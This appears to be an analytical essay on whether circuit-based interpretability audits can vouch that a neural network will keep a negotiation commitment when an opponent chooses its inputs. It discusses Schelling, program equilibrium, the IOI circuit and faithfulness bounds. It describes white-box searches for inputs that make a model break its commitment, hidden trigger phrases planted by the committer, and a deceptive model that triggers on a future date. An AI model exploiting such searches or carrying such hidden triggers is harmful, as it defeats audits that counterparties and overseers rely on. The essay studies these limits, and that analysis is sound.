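# Whether circuit analysis can vouch for a neural network's commitment when an opponent chooses the inputs

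## Commitments made through a neural network, and what a circuit says about them

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future actions so that others can rely on it or must take it into account. People commit themselves through contracts, deposits and public promises. An AI system could also, in principle, commit itself by handing its decisions to a fixed neural network and letting the other side inspect that network beforehand. The value of the inspection depends on how much can be learned from the network's internal workings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these workings and try to explain what a network does in terms of its parts. They usually explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that they consider responsible for that behaviour.

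Suppose a buyer uses a neural network to negotiate the price of a house by text. The network is the buyer's policy, the rule that turns each situation into an action. The buyer (the committer) announces that the network will refuse any price above $16,000 and gives the seller (the counterparty) an audit of the network and a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The auditors found a circuit that compares the asking price with the limit and triggers a refusal if the price is higher. On several thousand sample negotiations, the circuit alone behaved almost exactly like the whole network. The seller can study the audit, run the network at home as often as they like, and then choose every word the network will receive in the negotiation. The seller has to decide whether asking for $17,000 is hopeless.

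### Why binding oneself can pay

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Naming $16,000 as the limit achieves little, because both sides know that the buyer would rather pay $17,000 than walk away. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth. A seller who can see the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by giving up the option to pay more.

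The game of chicken has the same logic. Two drivers race towards each other, the one who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves both may die. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other can only swerve or crash. If swerving means a loss of 1 and crashing a loss of 1,000, the other driver swerves. This works only if the other driver sees the wheel being thrown out.

Schelling also described something close to the negotiating network: a bargaining agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, and whose inflexibility the other party can see. He recognized that such commitments could be undone. In the house example, the seller could find the third party and offer it a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A decade later, in *The Art of Commitment*, he wrote that when deterrence fails, it is usually because an adversary thinks it has spotted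 an option that the government left itself, "a loophole that it hadn't closed against itself". For a commitment made through a network, the corresponding loophole is an exception, meaning an input that the counterparty could bring about and on which the network does not act as the verified account of it predicts.

### Programs that take each other as input

A commitment can also make both sides better off. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

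Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game by letting each player submit a computer program that receives the other player's program as a text file before it acts. One such program has a single test:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

When both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else, even a version with one extra space, faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, and Tennenholtz calls a set of programs with that property a program equilibrium. He also showed that matching and punishing works far beyond this game. If a feasible outcome gives every player at least as much as that player could secure when all the others work together to minimize that player's payoff, some program equilibrium produces it.

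Later writers often call the copy-matching program CliqueBot, and few of them would use it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe Tennenholtz's equilibria as "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) relay a similar complaint that the criterion is too fragile for practice. If two honest programmers write the same rule in different words, their programs will defect against each other. To avoid this, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built programs that search for proofs about each other's behaviour in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

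The brittle version has advantages that become clear when one tries to replace the program with a network. It compares two files without analyzing what the other program does. It has two branches, and a reader can follow both in a few seconds. Its only input is the other program, so the opponent cannot use a long conversation to change its behavior. Tennenholtz also assumes a shared computer that runs the programs exactly as the players submitted them.

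Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, list model weights among the things that could serve as such programs, along with software code, company bylaws and constitutions. They also call full transparency a strong assumption. A company may, for example, let outsiders query a model while keeping its weights secret. Their game-theoretic model therefore gives each program only a belief about its opponent, which is a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency sustained more cooperation. The house seller is in an odd position on this scale because it has the complete text of the buyer's program but may have only a rough belief about what that program does.

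### Why a network is harder to read than a program

Training adjusts a neural network's weights in many small steps until the outputs score well. The result is a long series of multiplications and additions, with no comments and no hand-written branch such as "refuse above $16,000". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. Anyone who has the weights can compute the network's response to a given message exactly. But they can't check every possible message this way, because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about $10^{47}$ messages of just ten tokens.

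Two parties can easily check that their weights match bit for bit, but this does not solve the problem. In Tennenholtz's game that check is enough because the matched program is one line long, and anyone can read how it responds to a match. When the matched program is a network, the parties still have to find out how it responds.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä considers what this does to bargaining between advanced AI systems. She defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to get others to model its relevant actions and future behaviour in a way that agrees with its model of itself, or with its genuine intentions. She acknowledges that this is broader than ordinary usage, and keeps the phrase "commitment mechanism" for devices such as the discarded steering wheel. Under her definition, commitment ability depends on what the counterparty believes. Even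 if the buyer's network would hold to $16,000 in every possible conversation, the buyer would lack commitment ability if the seller expected the network to concede after enough pressure.

The definition also allows for failure without deceit. Leskelä notes that an agent's model of itself may not match what it ends up doing, and asks that the resulting noise be small enough not to disturb the bargaining. This condition is hard to meet with a trained network, because the buyer did not write the policy either and may sincerely vouch for a limit that the network will abandon in some conversation neither side has thought of.

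Leskelä doubts that interpretability closes the gap, because being able to interpret an agent's decisions does not directly mean that a bargaining partner can simulate them or otherwise verify them in a specific negotiation. She thinks such transparency is especially implausible when one side is much more capable than the other, and possibly when the situation is adversarial. Part of her reason is that a complex agent's modules are unlikely to separate cleanly enough for someone examining them one by one to rule out secret defection through modules that look trustworthy in isolation. She also points out that biologists have the complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the nematode *C. elegans* but still mostly do not understand how it works. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a later version of the essay, repeats the argument almost word for word.

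This argument is informal, and Leskelä hedges it. She offers no experiment, and "interpret" covers many techniques. Circuit analysis is a good test case for the doubt because its practitioners quantify their findings.

### What a circuit is

A language model such as GPT-2 small takes a piece of text and returns a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small computes the scores using 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block called an MLP. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLPs transform the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components read, so researchers can replace one component's contribution and measure how the final scores change.

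According to Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a university course page, most earlier work probed or patched parts of a model without tracing the whole path from input to answer. That began to change in 2022, and the best-known example is Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like this one:

*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

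The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task goes by the name of indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues claim that the model solves it with a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names that have appeared so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They assign each step to particular attention heads. *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where. *S-inhibition heads* (S for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where they steer attention away from both occurrences of "John". *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

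To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the answer. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's output, along chosen paths only, with its output on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the head mattered. After finding the heads that write the answer, they looked for the heads that direct those, and so on back to the names. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Surprisingly, two heads push against the correct answer, and eight others, the *backup name movers*, do little of the copying unless the regular name movers are disabled. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the regular name movers, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

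Ablation makes this account testable by replacing the outputs of the components outside the circuit, to see what the circuit does alone. The crudest method sets those outputs to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on a component's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used average outputs instead. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over real IOI sentences would still carry the information that one name occurs twice. They also computed a separate average for each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

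"The circuit alone" therefore slightly overstates how isolated the 26 heads are. The experimenters replace the other heads' activity with averages computed from sentences built from the same template, and they leave all the MLPs on. The model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is disabled, and Wang and colleagues leave the MLPs' role for later work. The averages are a bigger problem for the house seller, because a message that fits none of the templates has no such average, so the experiment does not define what the circuit alone would do with it.

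### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is the closeness of the match between the ablated network, with only the circuit intact, and the full network. One common measure is a ratio of performance. Write $f(C(x);x)$ for the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name when circuit $C$ runs on prompt $x$, and average it over the prompts:

$$F(C)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{IOI}}}\big[f(C(x);x)\big]$$

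Here $p_{\mathrm{IOI}}$ is the verified distribution, which consists of the inputs, with their frequencies, on which the researchers identified and checked the circuit. They generated these inputs from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The full model $M$ scores $F(M)=3.56$, a logit difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The circuit $C$ scores 0.46 lower, so $F(C)/F(M)$ is about 87%.

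Over 100,000 prompts, the full model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI in GPT-2 small as its test case, reports 79.7% accuracy in its own run, perhaps because it uses a stricter measure of success. A faithful circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

Because the ratio compares two averages, errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit that overshoots the model by 2 on half the prompts and undershoots it by 2 on the other half would score a perfect 100%. The ratio also covers only two tokens out of some 50,000.

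Many researchers therefore prefer the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. If the full network gives next token $y$ the probability $M(y\mid x)$ and the circuit gives it $C(y\mid x)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x)\big)=\sum_y M(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{M(y\mid x)}{C(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so an error on one prompt cannot offset an error on another. If the network gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, while the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.6)+0.1\log(0.1/0.4)$, about 0.23 with natural logarithms. The divergence is very large when the circuit gives almost no probability to an output the network often produces. Researchers usually score a circuit by averaging the divergence over the verified distribution. A good score is near zero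 with KL divergence, rather than near 100% as with the ratio.

Neither measure shows that the circuit is the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that contains two separate routes to the same answer, either of which suffices. A circuit with only one of the routes is perfectly faithful but misses half the mechanism. They therefore added a completeness test, which disables the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. The circuit passed when they chose the heads at random or disabled a whole class at a time. But when they used a greedy search to pick heads one by one to maximise the disagreement, the gap rose to as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, although it was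 clearly less complete.

That result ought to worry a bargaining partner more than the 87% reassures it, because a deliberate search for problems found them where random checks had not. However, the search was over which heads to disable, and a counterparty normally cannot disable heads, so the result does not yet show that a search over messages would also succeed.

### Three claims to keep apart

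When the buyer hands over the weights and the audit, it makes three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

"These weights will run" is a claim about who controls the network. Tennenholtz's shared computer makes it true by assumption. A real seller would have to know that the file it inspected is the file that will run in the negotiation, that the surrounding software passes on the network's refusals unaltered, and that the buyer cannot step in once those refusals start to hurt the buyer. A buyer who can secretly swap the network can escape the commitment, much as someone committed through Schelling's third party can escape if the third party will sell a release. Secure hardware or a trusted host might prevent this, and neither would require circuit analysis.

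"This circuit explains these prompts" is an average-case claim. In terms of KL divergence it states that, for a verified distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and some small $\varepsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x)\big)\Big]\le \varepsilon$$

Even with $\varepsilon=0$, this formula shows only that the circuit and the network agree on the verified prompts. It does not include the promise, so somebody still has to inspect the circuit and judge whether it computes "refuse above $16,000" or some other rule that gives the same answers on those prompts.

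"This policy will keep its commitment everywhere" is a worst-case claim. Let $R$ be the reachable situations, meaning all the inputs that the counterparty could bring about, and let $A(x)$ be the actions that the commitment allows in situation $x$. For the policy $\pi$, the claim is

$$\pi(x)\in A(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in R$$

The claim that would make asking for $17,000 hopeless contains no frequencies and no circuit, and a single exception makes it false.

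The IOI work includes a small example of the difference between the last two claims. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of their prompt. Both names then occur twice, so step two of the algorithm discards both and step three has nothing to output. The model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. The researchers do not fully know how the model processes the altered prompts. They saw the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", a pattern that was absent from the prompts they had verified and that their analysis does not cover. They got the idea for the attack from their knowledge of the circuit, but concede that someone could have found such sentences without it, given enough effort.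 A seller who has both the weights and the audit can search for such sentences with or without using the circuit.

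## Why a good average does not protect against a chosen input

The house seller has a favourable audit and a copy of the buyer's network. The argument that the seller should look for a way round the $16,000 limit anyway has six premises:

1. The auditors checked the circuit on a verified distribution $\mathcal{D}$, here several thousand sample negotiations.
2. Their check bounds an average error over $\mathcal{D}$, or the frequency of errors in it.
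3. The seller can bring about situations that are absent from $\mathcal{D}$ or very rare in it.
4. Some of those situations are exceptions to the audit's account of the network.
5. The seller can find an exception and produce it in the negotiation.
6. The seller gains by doing so.

If all six are true, the commitment fails. The first three alone support the weaker conclusion that the audit does not establish the worst-case claim. Two networks could contain the same circuit and behave identically on every input in $\mathcal{D}$, while in one of them a component outside the circuit triggers an acceptance whenever the message contains a certain sentence that never occurs in $\mathcal{D}$. Both networks would get the same faithfulness score, and studying the circuit would reveal the same comparison of price and limit in both. Only one of them keeps the commitment, and the seller can't determine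 from the audit which one the buyer has.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that premises 1 and 2 describe how researchers usually work. It proposes also bounding the high percentiles of the error, but a percentile still describes only one distribution. Premise 3 depends on the channel between the parties. It is almost certainly true if the seller can write free text. If the seller could only enter a whole-dollar price on a form, the auditors could run the network on every price up to a million dollars, and the premise would be false.

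Premises 4 and 5 are empirical claims about a particular network and opponent, and the first three premises don't imply them. A network may have no exceptions even though its audit can't show this. Premise 6, which concerns payoffs, looks obvious in the house sale because $17,000 is more than $16,000, but other bargains are less simple.

### How many exceptions a good score allows

Let $B$ be the set of exceptions and $p$ their share of the verified distribution:

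$$p=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[x\in B]$$

A small average KL divergence $\varepsilon$ limits $p$, but less than one might expect. If the divergence is at least $t$ on every exception, the exceptions contribute at least $pt$ to the average. KL divergence is never negative, so the other inputs can't offset this contribution. Therefore $pt\le\varepsilon$, or $p\le\varepsilon/t$.

Suppose each reply is either an acceptance or a refusal, and that on an exception the circuit alone refuses with probability 0.99 while the full network accepts with probability 0.99. The divergence there is $0.98\ln 99$, or about 4.5. An average divergence of 0.01 would be an excellent score, yet it allows $p$ to be as high as $0.01/4.5$, which means a complete reversal in as many as one negotiation out of 450.

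The auditors could also count exceptions directly. If they find none in 5,000 independent samples, they can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 0.06%. If the true value is one in a million, they had a 99.5% chance of finding none.

The seller can keep sampling after the auditors stop. With $n$ independent tries from $\mathcal{D}$, the probability of finding at least one exception is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-pn}$$

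If each try succeeds with probability $p$ of one in a million, a million tries have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and three million have about a 95% chance. At a hundred runs a second, three million tries take a little over eight hours. The seller runs them in private, so the buyer never sees the failures. The seller can easily recognize a success because the network accepts a price above the limit.

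This calculation assumes that $p$ is greater than zero and that the seller draws messages with the same frequencies as the auditors, which the seller has no reason to do.

### How far the average carries over to other inputs

Let $Q$ be the distribution of the inputs that the seller actually sends. Suppose there is a number $K$ such that no input is more than $K$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $\mathcal{D}$, so that $Q(x)\le K\,\mathcal{D}(x)$ for every $x$. Then

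$$Q(B)=\sum_{x\in B}Q(x)\;\le\;K\sum_{x\in B}\mathcal{D}(x)=Kp$$

This is a change-of-measure bound, which uses an event's probability under one distribution to bound its probability under another. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a version for classifiers that may decline to answer, and uses it to bound how often they decline on unfamiliar data. The same algebra works for any set of inputs.

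The bound is useful when $K$ is small. Suppose the housing market slumps and sellers become pushier, so that some kinds of message are 20 times as common as in the audit, and no kind has increased by more than that. If $p$ is one in a million, the network will make an exception in at most one negotiation out of 50,000. A buyer who faces thousands of ordinary sellers could reasonably rely on that.

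The bound gives no protection against a seller who has found one exception $x^*$ and sends nothing else. If $x^*$ has probability one in a billion under $\mathcal{D}$ and probability 1 under $Q$, then $K$ must be at least a billion. Since $x^*$ is one of the exceptions, $p$ is at least one in a billion, so $Kp$ is at least 1. The bound then guarantees only that the exception rate is at most 100%. The same is true for any single exception, because $K\ge 1/\mathcal{D}(x^*)$ and $p\ge\mathcal{D}(x^*)$, so making $p$ smaller doesn't help. $K$ also doesn't measure the seller's effort, since a one-in-a-billion message is as easy to send as a common one.

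Goldwasser and colleagues likewise argue that classifiers in general cannot avoid high error rates if an adversary can repeat any single mistake it finds. The seller needs the mistake only once, because one acceptance completes the sale.

If an input has probability zero under $\mathcal{D}$, no finite $K$ exists, so there is no bound. This is the normal case for circuits. In the IOI work, every English sentence that fits none of the templates has probability zero. A related inequality covers such inputs, but it is uninformative when $Q$ and $\mathcal{D}$ don't overlap. It bounds the exception rate under $Q$ by $p$ plus the total variation distance between $Q$ and $\mathcal{D}$ (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs), and without overlap that distance is 1.

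Widening $\mathcal{D}$ to cover every input does not solve this problem when an opponent chooses the input. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers adding noise to the training inputs, which in the limit makes every input equally likely. It warns that the harmful inputs in such a distribution may be highly unrealistic, with only a small fraction likely to turn up in practice. If messages are ten tokens long and all equally likely, each has a probability of about $10^{-47}$, so $K$ is about $10^{47}$ for a seller who sends one of them. To bring $Kp$ below 1, the auditors would have to show that $p$ is less than the probability of a single message, which means proving the worst-case claim that there are no exceptions.

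### Shift, luck and search

An exception can turn up because the world changed, because many people tried many things, or because someone searched for it. An audit provides a different amount of evidence about each of these cases.

In a natural distribution shift, the inputs change but nobody picks them for their effect on the network. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19 because its data contained none. If the shift only makes familiar inputs more or less common, the bound $Kp$ applies and may be reassuring. If it introduces new kinds of input, the bound fails even without an opponent. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes an extreme case, a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An audit that samples only negotiations set in 2026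 would give that trigger a weight of zero.

Random search needs many tries, but no knowledge of the network and no intent. Angell, Singhal and colleagues observe in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that with billions of queries a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. If one query in a billion produces an exception on average, a billion queries a day will produce at least one on about 63% of days. The researchers also criticize safety evaluations for concentrating on inputs and neglecting the randomness of the model's output. If the buyer's network picks its words partly at random, the seller can resend a failed message in the hope of a different reply.

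Directed search uses information about the network to decide what to try next, so the formula for independent tries does not limit it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, show how much difference this can make. They used small language models of one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. For each, they chose 256 tokens that the model would output on only one input in $10^5$ to one in $10^9$. They measured these frequencies by running the model on about four billion random inputs, then tested which methods could estimate them with only 65,536 model calls. That many random draws would have less than a 1% chance of producing a token with a frequency of one in ten million.

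Their more successful methods searched for inputs that produce the token. One starts from some input, picks a position at random, and uses the gradient (the rate at which the target token's score would change) to choose a replacement that is likely to raise the score. It repeats this many times. To make the estimate unbiased, the method weights each input that produces the token by the ratio of its original probability to its probability under the search. This weight, the inverse of the ratio behind $K$, is needed because a good search makes the useful inputs far more likely than they were. Both search methods clearly beat the best that random sampling could do with the same number of calls. The results concern single tokens and mostly meaningless inputs, while a seller needs a fluent exchange that ends in an acceptance. Still, they undermine any argument of the form "exceptions are one in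 ten million, so the seller would need about ten million tries".

How well an opponent can search for a damaging input depends on their access to the network. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) ranks attackers by this access. A black-box attacker knows only roughly what system they face, a gray-box attacker can also send it queries, and a white-box attacker has the weights and source code. The house seller is a white-box attacker, because the buyer handed over the weights so that the seller would believe the buyer's commitment. Opponents with much less access have often succeeded.

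Even if such an input exists, the seller may not be able to find it. Wu and Hilton mention a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can work backwards from a hash to an input, so finding an input with a particular hash is computationally hopeless, although it is easy to estimate how often a random input would have it. If the buyer's network conceded only to messages with one specific hash, the seller could read that rule in the weights and still never find a message that satisfies it. Premise 4 would probably be true and premise 5 false. Training is unlikely to produce exceptions this hard to find by accident, but the example shows why premise 5 needs separate evidence.

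### Could the circuit be a general rule?

The best reply to the argument is that an audit can identify the procedure a network follows, as well as measure its average performance on a sample. People trust a calculator because it carries out a procedure for addition that is the same for sums nobody has tried, not because somebody tested a random sample of sums. Similarly, if the circuit really compares the asking price with $16,000, the sample negotiations were only the means of finding it, and the explanation could hold for every price and every wording. The two-network example shows that this does not follow logically from the audit, but most good scientific inferences don't follow logically from their evidence either.

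Some experimental evidence supports the reply. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mechanism identified on familiar prompts could predict where a model would be right on unfamiliar ones. In one of their five tasks, which resembles the house sale, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and the unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their best method takes the internal value the model computes on the new prompt, such as the result of comparing the price with a bound, and inserts it into runs on familiar prompts. If these runs give the same answer as the new prompt did, the answer probably came from the known mechanism, and the method predicts that it is correct. Across the tasks, this improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%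 in AUC-ROC, a score for how reliably a predictor ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

So knowing a mechanism can be useful on prompts other than those that revealed it. But the unfamiliar prompts also lowered the models' accuracy, and the method distinguished the successes from the failures without showing that the mechanism keeps working. Huang and colleagues also chose the changes themselves and sampled prompts at random within each, so their score is another average over a second distribution, and a seller can look for inputs outside that distribution too.

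Other evidence suggests that how well circuits generalize varies a lot between tasks. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter while keeping the rule the same. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. Both circuits remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did.

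For sequence completion, where the model continues a pattern it has already seen, all nine pairs transferred in both directions, but for IOI only three of 21 did. In another task, the model had to recall which object was in which box. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Such a failure is not yet an exception in the seller's sense, because the full model may still answer questions about the eighth object well, using components that the first circuit leaves out. The failure shows only that a circuit that explains the behaviour on some inputs may not explain it on others. Likewise, the buyer's network might refuse high prices on every input but do so through several different mechanisms, only one of which the auditors have seen.

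Better discovery methods narrow this gap without closing it. Adding or removing a few examples can change which circuit a method finds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running the method on many random subsamples of the data and keeping only the components that it selects consistently. This guarantees, with high confidence, that these components would stay in the circuit after any change of up to $r$ examples in the dataset. If each subsample drops 90% of the examples and a component needs more than 95% of the votes, the paper's formula gives $r=5$. The resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate on shifted images. But the guarantee only covers which components belong in the circuit when the auditors' dataset changes slightly, not what the network will do when the seller writes a new input.

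The circuit with the best faithfulness score may not be the one that generalizes best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and finds that the more faithful one sometimes performs worse on held-out data. In one set of pairs where this happened, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

Even if the circuit compares the price with the limit correctly for every price and every wording, another part of the network might override it when the seller describes a medical emergency. This is the most important remaining problem for a commitment. Ablation shows only that the components outside the circuit made little difference on $\mathcal{D}$, so they could still affect the outcome on other inputs. A calculator has no such components, so the analogy makes the network seem more reliable than it is. The buyer needs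 to show both that the rule is general and that nothing else can decide the outcome.

That would be more believable if the auditors stated in advance which inputs the mechanism should handle and where it should break, and let somebody else choose the tests. The IOI work is a mixed precedent. Its algorithm correctly implied that repeating both names would cause trouble, but the model still got most of those prompts right, which the algorithm can't explain. The auditors could also test whether components outside the circuit can reverse a refusal at all, by giving them activity from very different conversations.

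The seller would learn more from a capable opponent's failed search than from another few thousand sampled negotiations. The Alignment Research Center suggests viewing a red team, a group hired to make a system fail, as a process that generates inputs with some probability of success. If a red team had the weights, the audit and a month of computing time and still found no input that worked, that would be good evidence that this probability is low for searches like its own. The seller may have a better method or two months of computing time, so its search could still succeed.

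## What an exception does to a bargain

An exception in the house sale is worth up to $1,000 to the seller. In general, what the counterparty can gain from an exception depends on whether the network is making a threat or a promise, and on what happens if an attempt to exploit the exception fails.

### Threats and promises

A threat is a commitment to do something the counterparty would dislike unless they comply, such as walking away from a sale both sides want, while a promise is a commitment to do something they would like. Both are more effective when they are credible, which is why *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". It can help parties trust each other, but it can also enable extortion and brinkmanship.

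A counterparty who has been threatened looks for an input on which the network fails to carry out the threat, while one who has been promised something looks for an input on which the network gives more than it promised. Suppose a shop's network promises to refund the $50 price of any lamp that arrives broken. A dishonest customer will look for a message that gets a refund for an intact lamp, or a refund of $500. Messages on which the network wrongly withholds a refund don't help this customer, though an honest customer might send one by accident.

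In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), Schelling notes that people have to keep their promises when the promises work, but have to carry out their threats only when the threats fail. If every seller believes the $16,000 limit, nobody sends the buyer's network a strange message, and its exceptions do no harm however many there are. But the shop's network has to handle every refund claim, and each claim is a chance for a customer to try a new wording.

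A committer might also know about an exception and plan to use it. If the buyer has a secret phrase that makes the network accept $17,000, the threat to walk away is a bluff, because the buyer can use the phrase to complete the sale when a seller holds out. A hidden exception is more dangerous to the other side in a promise than in a threat. The shop could wait until the customer has sent back the broken lamp, then use a phrase that makes the network deny the refund. A counterparty who suspects this has to worry about inputs the committer can bring about, as well as those they can bring about themselves.

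*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after observing it a limited number of times. It concludes that the leader can gain very little by misrepresenting the commitment. But this result applies to a follower whose observations reflect the strategy the leader will use. If the buyer saves the secret phrase for one important negotiation, the seller can observe thousands of other negotiations without learning anything about the phrase.

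### An illustration: demanding 60 of 100

In an invented example, A and B have to divide 100 units of a resource, which they would split evenly without any commitment. A hands the decision to a network built to reject any offer that gives A less than 60. If the network rejects B's offer, both get nothing. B can take 40, or look for an input that makes the network accept 30 for A, leaving B with 70.

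Suppose first that B has the network's weights and can search privately. The search costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$. Success raises B's share from 40 to 70, and after a failure B can still accept 40. The search is therefore worthwhile when

$$30q>c$$

If it costs one unit, B should search whenever the chance of success is above 1/30, or about 3%.

Now suppose that B can't run the network privately and must try an input in the real negotiation, where a refusal is final. B gets 70 if the input works, nothing if it fails, and a guaranteed 40 by accepting instead. B should try only if $70q>40$, so $q$ must exceed 4/7, or about 57%.

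A also has to consider these odds before committing. If B searches privately, A gets 60 when the search fails and 30 when it succeeds, so A expects

$$60(1-q)+30q=60-30q$$

This is better than an even split only when $q$ is below one third. The table shows the outcomes at four values of $q$ if a private search costs one unit and a live attempt costs nothing to prepare.

| $q$ | With private search, B will | A expects | B expects | With live attempts only, B will | A expects | B expects |
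|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | accept 40 | 60 | 40 | accept 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 10% | search | 57 | 42 | accept 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 50% | search | 45 | 54 | accept 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 70% | search | 39 | 60 | try an input | 21 | 49 |

At 50%, A does worse with the commitment than without it if B can search privately, but A gets the full 60 with the same network if B can't. At 70%, live attempts are bad for A and wasteful overall, because nearly a third of them leave both sides with nothing.

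These calculations use B's estimate of $q$, which may be wrong. If A's network has no exceptions but B thinks an attempt has a 70% chance of working, B will make a live attempt and both will get nothing. With private search, B learns of the failure in time to accept 40, so B loses only one unit by the mistake. Giving B the weights therefore protects A when B's doubts are unfounded, but exposes A if B has good reason to doubt the network.

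The more A demands, the more tempting a live attempt becomes for B. If A demands $D$ and the exception still gives B 70, B should try when $q>(100-D)/70$. That threshold is 57% for a demand of 60, 14% for 90, and 1.4% for 99. So even a very small doubt can defeat a demand that would be ideal if B had none. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* finds the same kind of fragility in most games where the players' interests are not directly opposed, and recommends commitments that give up a little of the leader's ideal payoff to keep the follower's response secure.

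People may leave some margin anyway. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 12 euros. In one version, the responder could first commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen amount. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, because the proposer would get 2 without an agreement. Responders demanded about half, and in the later rounds almost no money went to waste. The researchers think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best. Their subjects could not search for exceptions, though, because the computer enforced every commitment.

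The 57% threshold also holds only if refusals are final. If B can try an odd message, get a refusal and then accept 40, B loses little more by trying messages in the live negotiation than by searching privately. Schelling describes states testing each other's commitments in this way and pretending the trespass was accidental if they meet resistance. B could blame a bad translation. A could prevent this by having the network end the negotiation after any improper message, but then a real translation error would leave both sides with nothing.

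### Showing the network shows its weak points

A wants to prove that the network demands 60, but the proof should not help B search the network. Schelling noticed this difficulty with military threats. A country that stations troops in a disputed area to prove that it will fight also shows its enemy where the troops are.

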